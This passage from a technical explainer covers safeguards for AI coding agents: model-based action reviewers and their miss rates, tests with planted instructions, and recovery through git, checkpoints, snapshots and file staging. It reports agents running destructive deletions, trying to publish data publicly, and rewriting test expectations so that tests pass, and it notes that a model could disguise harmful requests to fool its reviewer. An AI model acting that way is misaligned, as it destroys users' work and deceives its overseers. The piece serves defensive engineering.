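For the same reason, the reports can't be used to rank the tools. Claude Code may account for the most reports because it has more users, or because its users report faults more often. The reports also can't show how much risk a user adds by switching off prompts. Actions that ran without approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that prompts make almost no difference, because the figures cover different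 tools and periods, and the reports don't come from a random sample of sessions.

### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to approval fatigue by having a second model review actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and has since made it the default for interactive sessions. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks. The harness applies the user's own rules first, except any that would allow arbitrary code to run. It then allows most reads, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands that change something, go to the reviewer. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through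 the same evidence step by step, and its second answer decides whether the action is blocked.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to accept a bad action. It leaves out the results because they may contain hostile text from a file or web page.

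This protection leaves the reviewer with less evidence about what a command would do. If the agent wrote `setup.py` during the session, the reviewer has the script's contents, because writing a file is a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the reviewer may have little more than the command's text. Anthropic has filled one such gap by having Claude Code run `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and give the result to the reviewer. `git status` normally leaves out ignored files, so the result might not show that the booking system's configuration file was at risk.

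The Codex reviewer has more context but checks fewer actions. It receives relevant tool results and can make read-only checks of its own, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, but it runs only when the agent asks for something that needs approval, such as leaving the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

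The two companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
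| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of planted instructions | Missed 0.7% |

The rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company used its own test cases. The last figure covers only attacks that ran hostile code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, though they judged most of those misses too minor to block. The 0.9% refusal rate may also overstate false alarms, because users sometimes approve requests they should have refused.

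Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", since it comes from real actions by agents that were trying to help. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be half that or nearly twice as high. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

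Anthropic could reduce the misses by accepting more false alarms. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, about 20 times as many as the full process. A false alarm is usually a minor problem, because the agent sees the refusal and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user.

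In the study of 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only six of the 116 that the reviewer missed, so a second check by equally inattentive people would have added little. The result doesn't apply to someone who reads each command carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that for such a user, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

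Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in their tasks.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested Claude Code's reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used the first results to strengthen it.

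Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode's reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains most of the Claude result. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access, which suggests that Codex's safeguards prevented many of the attacks. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

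Neither company guarantees that its reviewer will stop every harmful command. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions.

### Harms that only a gate can stop

Some commands still need to be checked before they run because some effects, such as leaking a secret, cannot be undone. Even YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built to make agents' file changes reversible, prompts the user before a program reads a sensitive file.

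Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Deleting the page later would not have helped if someone had already copied the report. In another case, the reviewer stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

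For harms like these, even an imperfect check is valuable. A reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands still stops the other 89%, while restoring a copy of the files can't retrieve data that has left the machine.

Some gates don't depend on a model's judgement. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the agent in the booking system from using shell commands to issue the refund, email the customers or upload the key, even if nobody had foreseen those mistakes. It would not have covered a separate email or payment tool from another supplier, which would need its own gate.

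If a task needs the network, the user can allow limited access. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode.

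## Undoing file changes with git and with a coding tool's checkpoints

When a harmful edit gets past every check, the developer needs an earlier copy of the file. Git keeps the versions that somebody committed, and many coding tools save their own checkpoints while the agent works.

### How git keeps old versions

A file in a git project can exist in up to three forms. The working file is the one in the project folder, which the developer, the agent and any other program can change. The command `git add` copies its current contents to the staging area, which holds a draft of the next commit. Despite its name, the staging area doesn't keep an agent's changes out of the working files. The command `git commit` then stores the draft as a commit linked to the previous one.

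A branch is a name for the newest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward with each new commit. HEAD is git's name for the commit the developer is working from. Git stores all of this in the project's `.git` folder.

Many git commands that seem to delete history only move a branch, so that it no longer leads to certain commits. The commits stay in `.git` for some time, and the developer can recover them by creating a branch that points to them. The developer can find them in the reflog, where git records the commit HEAD points to each time HEAD changes. In an example from Git's handbook, a developer resets a branch to commit `1a410ef`, so the branch no longer includes the later commit `ab1afef`. The first line of the reflog records the reset, and the next shows `ab1afef`. The command `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` then creates a branch at that commit.

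Reflog entries expire after 90 days by default, according to Git's manual, but entries that the current tip of the branch no longer leads to expire after 30 days (Hamano, *git reflog*). Someone looking for a lost commit should count on 30 days, because the shorter limit applies to commits that a reset has cut off.

The data may survive a little longer than its reflog entry, because git deletes old data only during a cleanup called garbage collection. According to Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, git occasionally checks whether a cleanup is due, and usually does nothing. When it does clean up, it removes data that no commit leads to and that is a few months old. Until then, `git fsck --full` can list commits and file contents that nothing else points to. It lists them by long identifiers instead of file names, so the developer may have to open many to find the right one.

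| What happened | How to get it back | How long this works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited or deleted a tracked file and did not commit | `git restore` with the file's name, if the good version is in the staging area | While that version stays there |
| The agent committed a bad change | `git revert` with the commit's identifier | While the repository keeps the history |
| A reset or rebase cut off good commits | `git reflog`, then `git branch` | About 30 days by default |
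| The reflog entry is gone | `git fsck --full`, then `git branch` | Until garbage collection |
| Somebody staged a version, then replaced it before committing | `git fsck --full`, then `git show` | Until garbage collection |
| Somebody edited a file and never staged or committed the edit | Git has no copy | – |

The last row applies for most of an ordinary working day. If a developer works on a file for three hours without running `git add`, git has stored none of that work.

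Git also has no copy of a new file until somebody adds it, and normally none of an ignored file. Developers usually tell git to ignore local settings, passwords, test databases and large data files, some of which are harder to replace than source code. Git doesn't track files outside the project folder either. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent installing a tool server corrupted and then deleted the user's settings file, losing every server's configuration and access tokens. A commit in the project would not have preserved them.

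### A procedure for the developer

Git can undo an agent's work reliably only if the developer prepares before the agent starts. For the booking system, the preparation and the later undo would go as follows:

1. Run `git status` to list changed and new files, and commit everything worth keeping. Then run `git status --ignored` and copy any ignored file that would be hard to recreate to a place where the agent can't write.
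2. Push the commit to a repository on another machine.
3. Create a separate folder and branch for the agent, with a command such as `git worktree add -b fix-cancellations ../booking-agent`, and start the agent there.
4. When the agent finishes, run `git status` and `git diff main` in its folder and read the changes before merging them.
5. Keep the good changes and undo the rest.

The folder in step 3 is a worktree, a second set of working files that belongs to the same repository. The agent can edit, build and run tests in it while the developer keeps working in the original folder. A new worktree contains only the files git tracks, so the booking system's ignored configuration file would have stayed in the original folder. If the tests needed that file, the developer could have copied it into the worktree, and the agent would have deleted only the copy.

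An agent working in a worktree can still reach the original folder by using its full path in a shell command, and both folders depend on the same `.git` folder. Only a sandbox or a separate user account can confine the agent to the worktree.

Reading the changes in step 4 matters because passing tests can hide damage. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that rewrote the tests' expected results instead of fixing the program. They also point out that a user may not notice deleted code, especially if the errors disappear too. `git diff` shows both kinds of change, but it leaves out new files until somebody adds them, so the developer also needs `git status`.

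A commit message is no substitute for the diff. *claude code ate my repo* describes a project in which one script staged each file Claude edited and another committed the result automatically. The project's git index, the file that holds the staging area, became corrupted and disappeared. When the first script next ran, git created a new index containing one file. The second script then committed it, and git recorded the other 875 files as deleted. A model wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", which described the diff fairly but made the accident look like deliberate cleanup. The previous commit still listed all 876 files, so a developer who read the diff could have restored them, provided that their stored contents were intact.

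For step 5, the right way to undo a change depends on how far it has got. If the agent has not staged or committed its edit, `git restore` restores the last version of the file saved in git. If nothing on the agent's branch is worth keeping, the developer can leave the branch unmerged. Once the change is on the main branch and colleagues have built on it, `git revert` is safer than moving the branch back to an earlier commit, because it adds a new commit that reverses the bad one and leaves later commits in place.

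Reverting one commit also avoids much of the damage that Waghmare and Sufi measured when they restored whole files, which erased another person's edits each time. `git revert` keeps a colleague's changes to other parts of the file, and if the colleague has changed the same lines, it stops so that the developer can resolve the conflict.

The developer should keep the agent's branch for a while, even if the work looks worthless. Each worktree has its own HEAD with its own reflog. Removing the worktree deletes that reflog, and deleting the branch deletes the branch's reflog. If the developer does both, commits that existed only on that branch have no reflog entry left, and the developer needs `git fsck` to find them.

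### Git commands that remove the way back

Coding agents run git commands all the time, and some of these commands destroy work that git cannot restore. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, a short blog post from May 2026, lists three reports from Claude Code's issue tracker in which the agent destroyed a user's uncommitted work with such commands. The reports were filed within two weeks by unconnected users running different versions on Windows and macOS. Three reports are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that the problem was not limited to one machine or version.

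The most familiar of these commands, `git reset --hard`, moves the branch to a chosen commit and overwrites the tracked working files to match. Any commits this removes from the branch can still be found through the reflog, but edits that were never staged or committed are lost. Packt's guide to git explains that git can't distinguish an accidental `git reset --hard` from a deliberate one, so it recommends committing or stashing current work before trying to recover anything else. (Stashing stores uncommitted changes in the repository and removes them from the working files.) The advice also applies to `git restore`, which discards the developer's uncommitted edits to a file along with the agent's.

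`git clean` deletes new files that nobody has added to git. With `-x`, it deletes ignored files too, so an agent that runs `git clean -fdx` to get a fresh build can also delete the local settings and the test database. Git never had copies of these, and the reflog does not list them.

A force push, `git push --force`, replaces a branch on the remote repository with the local version, even if that drops commits other people pushed. The dropped commits may survive in a colleague's copy of the repository, but someone has to notice the loss before that copy is out of date or gone. Hosting services can refuse force pushes to chosen branches, which stops an agent with permission to push ordinary commits from overwriting those branches.

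Some tools rewrite the history and clean up immediately afterwards, which eliminates the usual 30 days for recovering lost commits. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes such a case with `git filter-repo`, a program for removing files from every commit in a repository. The command also ran garbage collection, so the lost commits were gone. It included `--force`, which overrides the program's refusal to run on anything but a fresh copy of the repository.

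In that case, an agent rebuilt most of the developer's project in a few hours from Claude Code's session logs, which include the text it writes to files and the contents of files it reads. The git history stayed lost. Session logs can help in an emergency, but they contain only what passed through the agent's tools, so they would not include a file that the agent deleted without ever opening.

Deleting the `.git` folder removes the commits, the reflog and the staging area, so recovery then depends on having another copy of the repository. That copy must be outside the folders being deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a deletion that covered the whole home directory, where developers commonly keep their projects. A second copy in a neighboring folder would have been deleted too.

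### Checkpoints taken by the tool's file editor

Because git depends on somebody committing at the right time, several coding tools save copies of files automatically. When an agent uses one of Claude Code's built-in tools for changing files, the harness saves the old version just before the change, according to Anthropic's guide for developers building their own agents on Claude Code.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. To go back, the user types `/rewind` or presses the escape key twice with nothing in the input box, then picks a prompt from a list. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both. When restoring files, Claude Code returns the files it edited to their earlier contents and deletes the files it created.

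A user can't use the rewind menu to return to a point between two prompts. If the agent makes 40 good edits and one bad one in response to a single prompt, rewinding to that prompt removes all 41. A user who wants finer control can split the task into several prompts, or ask the agent to commit after each step and use git to undo a single commit.

Anthropic states that Claude Code keeps the file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. After 130 prompts, for example, the user can no longer restore the files to how they were before any of the first 30. Checkpoints remain available if the user closes a session and resumes it later, but Claude Code deletes the copies after about 30 days, a period the user can extend with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. A rewind after the deletion can fail with the message "No files were restored".

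The design leaves several kinds of change uncovered:

- **Shell commands.** If the agent deletes, moves or rewrites a file through the shell, the harness has not saved a copy first. There is one exception. If the agent had already changed the same file with a built-in tool in the main conversation, an earlier copy exists, and rewinding to it also removes what the shell command did.
- **Subagents.** A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a task. Claude Code usually does not record a subagent's edits in the user's checkpoints, even if the subagent used the built-in tools. The edits of a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a separate agent in the foreground are an exception, but such skills run in the background by default. Anthropic tells users to undo all other subagent edits with git.
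- **Other people and other sessions.** Claude Code normally has no copy of a file that only the user, a colleague or another session has edited. If one of them edits a file that the current session also changed, a rewind can replace their edits too.
- **Links.** Claude Code skips any file that is a symbolic link (a pointer to a file somewhere else) or a hard link (a second name for the same file). It warns the user how many files it has skipped.

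The last gap is more common than it sounds because the package manager pnpm fills projects with hard links and many developers keep their personal settings in one folder and link to them from elsewhere. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to reverse its edit to such a file. Claude then tries to recreate the old version from the conversation, and the result may not match the original exactly.

Before version 2.1.216, a rewind in Claude Code wrote and deleted files through links, so undoing changes in one project could have altered files elsewhere. Claude Code now skips links. It also skips a file if its folder no longer leads to the same location as when the harness saved the copy.

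An agent can erase work that neither git nor a coding tool's checkpoints can restore. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a subagent that added 25 drafts to a file tracked by git. The main agent then ran `git rebase --skip` and erased them all. A rebase replays a series of commits one by one on top of a new starting point. The `--skip` option drops the commit on which the replay has stopped and resets the working files, including changes unrelated to that commit. Nobody had committed the drafts, and Claude Code's checkpoints do not normally include a subagent's edits.

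Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit have to turn checkpoints on. Their program saves the identifier of a user's message and can later restore the files, but not the conversation, to their state at that message. The program can also do this automatically when a check fails, for example when the tests stop passing. This avoids waiting for a person, but it undoes only problems that the check detects and the checkpoint covers.

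### Checkpoints in a hidden git repository

Other tools save the state of the whole project. They create a second git repository outside the project folder and commit to it at each checkpoint, which leaves the user's own git history unchanged. Gemini CLI and Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, both used this design in late 2025.

A hidden repository can undo changes that Claude Code's method misses. The harness compares the project's files with the last saved version, so it detects changes whether a built-in tool, a subagent or a shell command made them. But what the repository can restore depends on when the harness saves. Cline saved a checkpoint after each tool call. Gemini CLI saved one only before its own file tools made a change, and only if the user had switched the feature on. If a shell command damaged a file that the user had edited since the last checkpoint, the user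 would have lost those edits.

This method also has some of git's limits. It does not cover files outside the project, and it misses ignored files if the hidden repository follows the project's ignore rules. Repeatedly saving a project with many large files takes time and disk space, which gives the tool's makers a reason to leave more files out.

The remaining tools differed in how much they relied on the user's own repository. Cursor and VS Code Copilot kept checkpoints of their agents' changes apart from the project's git history. OpenCode's undo command used git internally, so it worked only if the project was a git repository. OpenAI advised Codex users to make a git commit before and after each task.

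Makers of coding tools often change how checkpoints work, so a user who plans to rely on them should test the installed version in a practice folder, which takes a few minutes. The user asks the agent to edit one file with its normal editor, change a second with a shell command, delete a third that git ignores, and have a subagent edit a fourth. The user then restores the checkpoint and checks which files have returned to their original state.

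### One session undone by both methods

Suppose the developer of the booking system committed all tracked files before the session and ran Claude Code in the original project folder. The agent edited the cancellation code, deleted the ignored configuration file, created a new source file, changed the developer's shell settings in the home directory, and started a subagent that edited the email template.

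| Change | Git | Claude Code's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited a tracked source file with its built-in editor | Restores the committed version | Restore the version from before the chosen prompt |
| The agent created a new source file with its built-in editor | Lists the file as new, and the developer deletes it | Delete the file |
| The agent deleted an ignored configuration file through the shell | No copy | Normally no copy |
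| The agent changed a settings file outside the project | No copy | Restore it only if the agent used its built-in editor and the file is not a link |
| A subagent edited a tracked email template | Restores the committed version | Usually leave the subagent's version in place |

Neither git nor the checkpoints can undo every change, and a developer who uses only the checkpoints may end up with a mix of old and new files. Rewinding would restore the old cancellation code but leave the subagent's new email template, which might refer to functions that no longer exist. The project could then fail in a way that neither the old version nor the agent's version would have.

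Before undoing an agent's changes, the developer should commit the present state, faults included, to a spare branch. The developer can then reverse the undo and recover any of the agent's work that later proves useful. However, rewinding to a checkpoint changes files but not git's records, so any commit that the agent or the developer made during the session stays in the history.

The developer can then return to the original branch, whose last commit dates from before the session. Git restores the committed versions of the source code and the email template, and the new file stays on the spare branch. The rewind menu is still useful for the settings file in the home directory, which git never tracked. After both steps, `git status` should report no changes. It would also report none if the configuration file were missing, because git ignores that file, so the developer has to check for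 it separately.

Checkpoints are more convenient when the developer has been working for an hour without committing. Suppose the developer spends that hour editing the cancellation code by hand, then asks the agent to tidy it up and dislikes the result. Restoring the last git commit would also discard the hour's work. The checkpoint keeps the developer's edits because it holds the file as it was just before the agent's change. Anthropic describes checkpoints as quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using git for permanent history.

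### The deletion of 48,000 files

Neither git nor checkpoints protected against the September 2026 incident with the Windows junctions. The developer had given Claude Code 11 repairs to make to software for analysing past prices of stock options. TechRadar reports that ten went smoothly. The last required a fresh copy of the test environment, so the agent set out to delete the old one.

The most detailed explanation comes from the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz. According to its article *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, Claude Code wrote its own Python script for the deletion, with a safeguard against following symbolic links. The safeguard did not recognise junctions, which are a different kind of pointer, so the script passed through them into the live folder and kept deleting. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, 48,218 of which did not belong to the test environment. It deleted more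 than 500 files a second, so the developer had little chance to stop it by hand.

The script also deleted the parts of `.git` that hold the stored contents, the branches and the reflog, which might have helped locate a lost commit. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but without the stored contents, `git fsck` had nothing to find.

Claude noticed the damage and told the developer, but the warning could not make up for the missing copy. Zhong and colleagues found that agents recognised the harm and apologised in only 21% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known.

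Reddit commenters blamed the developer for not pushing the project to a remote repository such as GitHub. A remote copy would have saved the project's history and the committed version of every tracked file. But the script deleted 48,218 files from the live folder, and if the index was complete, git tracked only 7,221. Even an up-to-date remote could then have restored no more than 15% of the deleted files. Some of the rest may have been git's own storage files, which a remote copy would make unnecessary. The others were untracked, and because the project was built on market data, they may well have included that data.

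Claude Code's checkpoints could not have restored the deleted files, because the deletion ran as a script through the shell. A worktree would not have protected the live files either, because the test environment contained junctions that pointed back to them. The live files would have survived if the test environment had contained only real copies, or if the script had run under an account that could read the live files but not delete them.

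The developer needed a recent backup of the whole folder, including the files git ignored, on another disk or machine to recover everything. Commenters also suggested Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier states of a disk, but it helps only if it was running before the deletion. File recovery software can sometimes find deleted contents that the computer has not yet overwritten, but this becomes less likely as other programs write to the disk. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, nobody has given definite information on how many of the files were recovered.

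All of these reports rely on the same deleted Reddit post, so their agreement doesn't confirm the numbers. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the file deletion as alleged. The mechanism is plausible, and a developer can check for the same weakness by listing the links in a test folder before letting an agent empty it.

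## Restoring whole systems from snapshots and holding changes for review

Neither git nor Claude Code's checkpoints cover every change an agent can make. A snapshot saves the state of a whole file system, container or machine, regardless of which program changed it. If the developer of the booking system had taken a disk snapshot before the session, it would have included the ignored configuration file.

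A snapshot only helps after the harm has happened. Staging keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.

### How copy-on-write works

Because copying a whole disk before every command would take too long, most snapshot systems use copy-on-write, which leaves data in place until something changes it.

A file system stores a file in blocks and keeps a list of the blocks that belong to it. Suppose the configuration file consists of blocks A, B and C. To take a snapshot, the file system saves the list without copying the blocks. If the agent then changes the middle of the file, the file system writes the new contents to a free block, B2, and updates the live file's list to point to it, while the snapshot's list still points to B.

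| Moment | Live file | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The agent changes the middle of the file | A, B2, C | A, B, C |
| The agent deletes the file | – | A, B, C |
| The user restores the snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The file system keeps a block as long as any list includes it, so the deletion frees B2 but not A, B or C. A new snapshot takes up almost no space, and it grows only as the live files change.

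This suits agents because each step they take changes little. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software and found that an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored files and 12.2% of the running program's memory.

The live files and the snapshot share blocks, so a disk failure can destroy both. Protecting against that requires a full copy on another disk.

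### What each kind of snapshot saves

ZFS and Btrfs are file systems with built-in copy-on-write snapshots, which can save an entire file system or a part the user has chosen in advance. Zhong and colleagues point out that users of other file systems would have to move their data to ZFS or Btrfs first.

An overlay file system places a writable layer on top of read-only ones and presents them to programs as a single set of files. When a program first changes a file from a lower layer, the overlay normally copies the whole file to the top layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes such a file, the overlay adds a marker that hides it. Discarding the top layer brings back the original files.

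Containers, which give programs their own files and processes but share the computer's operating system, often use overlays. Docker, a common container system, can save the layer of changed files but not the state of running programs.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a running program's memory and its list of open files, but not the contents of those files.

A virtual machine snapshot saves the memory of a whole simulated computer, including its operating system, and sometimes its disk. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, needs a separate disk snapshot. E2B, a sandbox system for agents built on Firecracker, saves memory and disk together.

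Dong and colleagues give these typical times, with their own measurements for E2B and for restoring with CRIU:

| Method | Saves files | Saves running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy of a folder | Yes | No | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Btrfs snapshot | Yes | No | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Docker layer, then restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| CRIU | No | Yes | 0.1–1 s | About 0.1 s |
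| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.1–0.7 s |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |

All of these are fast enough for a person undoing one mistake, so what the snapshot covers matters more than its speed.

### How often, how wide and where

Restoring a snapshot erases every change made after it. If an agent works well for two hours and then deletes a folder, restoring a snapshot from the start of the session recovers the folder but erases the two hours of good work. Taking a snapshot after each command limits the loss to the last command.

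Most commands need no snapshot because they only read files. In one test by Dong and colleagues, 77% of the steps that would otherwise have triggered a full snapshot were read-only. An optional setting skips the full snapshot for these steps. It uses a list of commands that only read, such as `cat` and `grep`, and treats every other command as a possible change. If a listed command does change a file, the system still saves the file's state.

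Choosing how much to cover is harder. A snapshot of the project alone would miss any harm the agent does elsewhere on the disk, but restoring a snapshot of the whole disk would also undo the user's own work since it was taken. Suppose the developer takes a snapshot of the whole disk at 10:00 and writes a report while the agent works. If the agent deletes the configuration file at noon, rolling back the disk would restore that file but erase the report.

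The developer can avoid this by copying only the damaged files out of the snapshot. This also preserves evidence because, as Zhong and colleagues note, a ZFS rollback discards everything after the restored snapshot, including any trace of what went wrong. The developer can also give the agent its own container or virtual machine with a copy of the project, so that a rollback affects only the agent's work.

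The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshot. An agent with administrator rights can usually delete snapshots on its own machine. If it works inside a virtual machine, the host computer can keep the snapshots where the agent can't reach them. This setup would have protected the developer in the Windows junctions incident.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

With staging, the agent works on a view of the files. Its programs can read, change and delete files as usual, but the real files stay the same until the user releases the changes. The user can therefore stop a harmful change before it reaches the real files, as with prevention, but nobody has to foresee the harm and the agent can work without stopping to ask, as with recovery. Discarding the staged changes doesn't affect the user's own work.

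An ordinary overlay is a simple way to hold an agent's changes for review. The agent works in the top layer, and the user later copies the changes to the real files or discards them. Zhong and colleagues found two weaknesses in this method. Renaming a large file is slow because the overlay copies its contents. The top layer also holds only the combined result of all the agent's commands, so the user can't undo just one of them. Adding a layer after each command solves the second problem but slows file access, and in their test the standard Linux overlay failed at about 50 snapshots.

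They built YoloFS to avoid both problems. It is a Linux file system that runs on top of the existing one, so users don't have to move their data. It works as follows:

1. **Run the command in the view.** The harness passes each command to YoloFS, which makes every file access go through the view, whether the command uses `rm`, Python or a compiled program.
2. **Stage the changes.** When a program opens a real file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the program change the copy. A map records whether each path now leads to a staged copy, a real file or nothing. To delete a file, YoloFS sets its path to "nothing" and leaves the real file in place. To rename a file, it changes only the map.
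3. **Keep a journal.** YoloFS adds every change in the map to a journal, together with what the path led to before.
4. **Take a snapshot after each command.** YoloFS puts a marker in the journal. If a later command changes a file staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy first and keeps the old one.
5. **Show the agent what changed.** The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. It can return to any earlier snapshot, and YoloFS then rebuilds the map from the journal. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
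6. **Let the user decide.** At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and releases or discards them. The agent can't release its own changes.

In the booking system, the agent would have deleted the configuration file only from its view. The review would have listed the deletion, and the developer could have rejected it before it affected the real file.

Staging can't undo an agent reading a secret, so YoloFS also lets the user set permissions by path. The user can allow all access, require approval for any access, require approval only for changes, allow only reading, or deny all access. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a file or subfolder has a rule of its own.

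If an agent runs a routine build command and a malicious package tries to read the user's access key, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user only has to judge a path and an operation, which is much easier than working out what a build command might do.

YoloFS stages only files, so a command run in the view can still send an email or change a remote database. It also leaves conflicts between several people or agents to other tools. The release step replaces the real file with the staged version, so a developer who edited the real file during the session could lose that edit. Comparing the two versions before the release would prevent this.

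Staging barely slowed the computer. Reading and writing a large staged file was at most 2% slower than on the ordinary file system. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel several times, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to release more than 100,000 files.

### How well agents and users catch staged mistakes

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For instance, a program meant to check code for style errors also deleted source files. In three tasks, the agent could find the damage by reading a single script. In five, it had to go through one or more other files to reach the script, and in three, the command was a compiled program without source code.

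The researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and gave it no extra instruction to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks, and in the remaining one it decompiled the program and asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in eight tasks and restored the snapshot from before the command. After the style checker deleted two files, for example, the agent reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool".

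In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original. The other two replaced the user's settings, and the agent took this for a normal part of installing software or fixing a configuration. The real files were still intact in all three, so the user could have rejected the changes.

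The researchers did not test whether users would have done so. Their projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made two deleted files easy to spot. A normal build can change thousands of files, and a user who approves prompts without reading them may also approve a long list of changes unread. The researchers designed both YoloFS and the tasks, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate how often an agent would catch such damage in ordinary work.

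They then ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project or behind a symbolic link.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code, mostly because it never asked about files inside the project. But Codex asked no more often than YoloFS and completed every task, using a sandbox that allowed changes inside the project without keeping the old versions.

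Two details of the test favour YoloFS. The researchers counted only interruptions that stopped the agent from continuing, which excluded the review at the end of a session. They also compared YoloFS with Claude Code in a mode that asked before most shell commands, although auto mode, now the default, asks much less often.

### Restoring running programs

Restoring the files doesn't restore the programs that use them. If the booking system's test server loaded its settings before the restore, it may keep using those settings even though they no longer match the disk. Restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since its state was saved.

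A developer can usually just restart the server, but restarting is too slow for systems that let an agent try many approaches and go back whenever one fails. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a single attempt to repair a program involved about 28 restores on average. Restoring the files from a plain copy, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds each time, and copying the files accounted for almost none of that.

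DeltaBox saves the files and the running agent together. It waits until the agent has finished an action, so that no file is half written. It then freezes the top layer of an overlay filesystem and adds a new layer. At the same time, it makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original through copy-on-write, and uses CRIU to write a slower backup to disk. To go back, DeltaBox selects the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate. The agent receives its next command only when both the files and the process are ready.

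Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average and caused no delay, because it happened while the agent was waiting for the language model. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already removed the frozen duplicate to save memory. Saving and restoring took up 1–2% of the total running time, compared with 39–51% for E2B and another virtual machine system.

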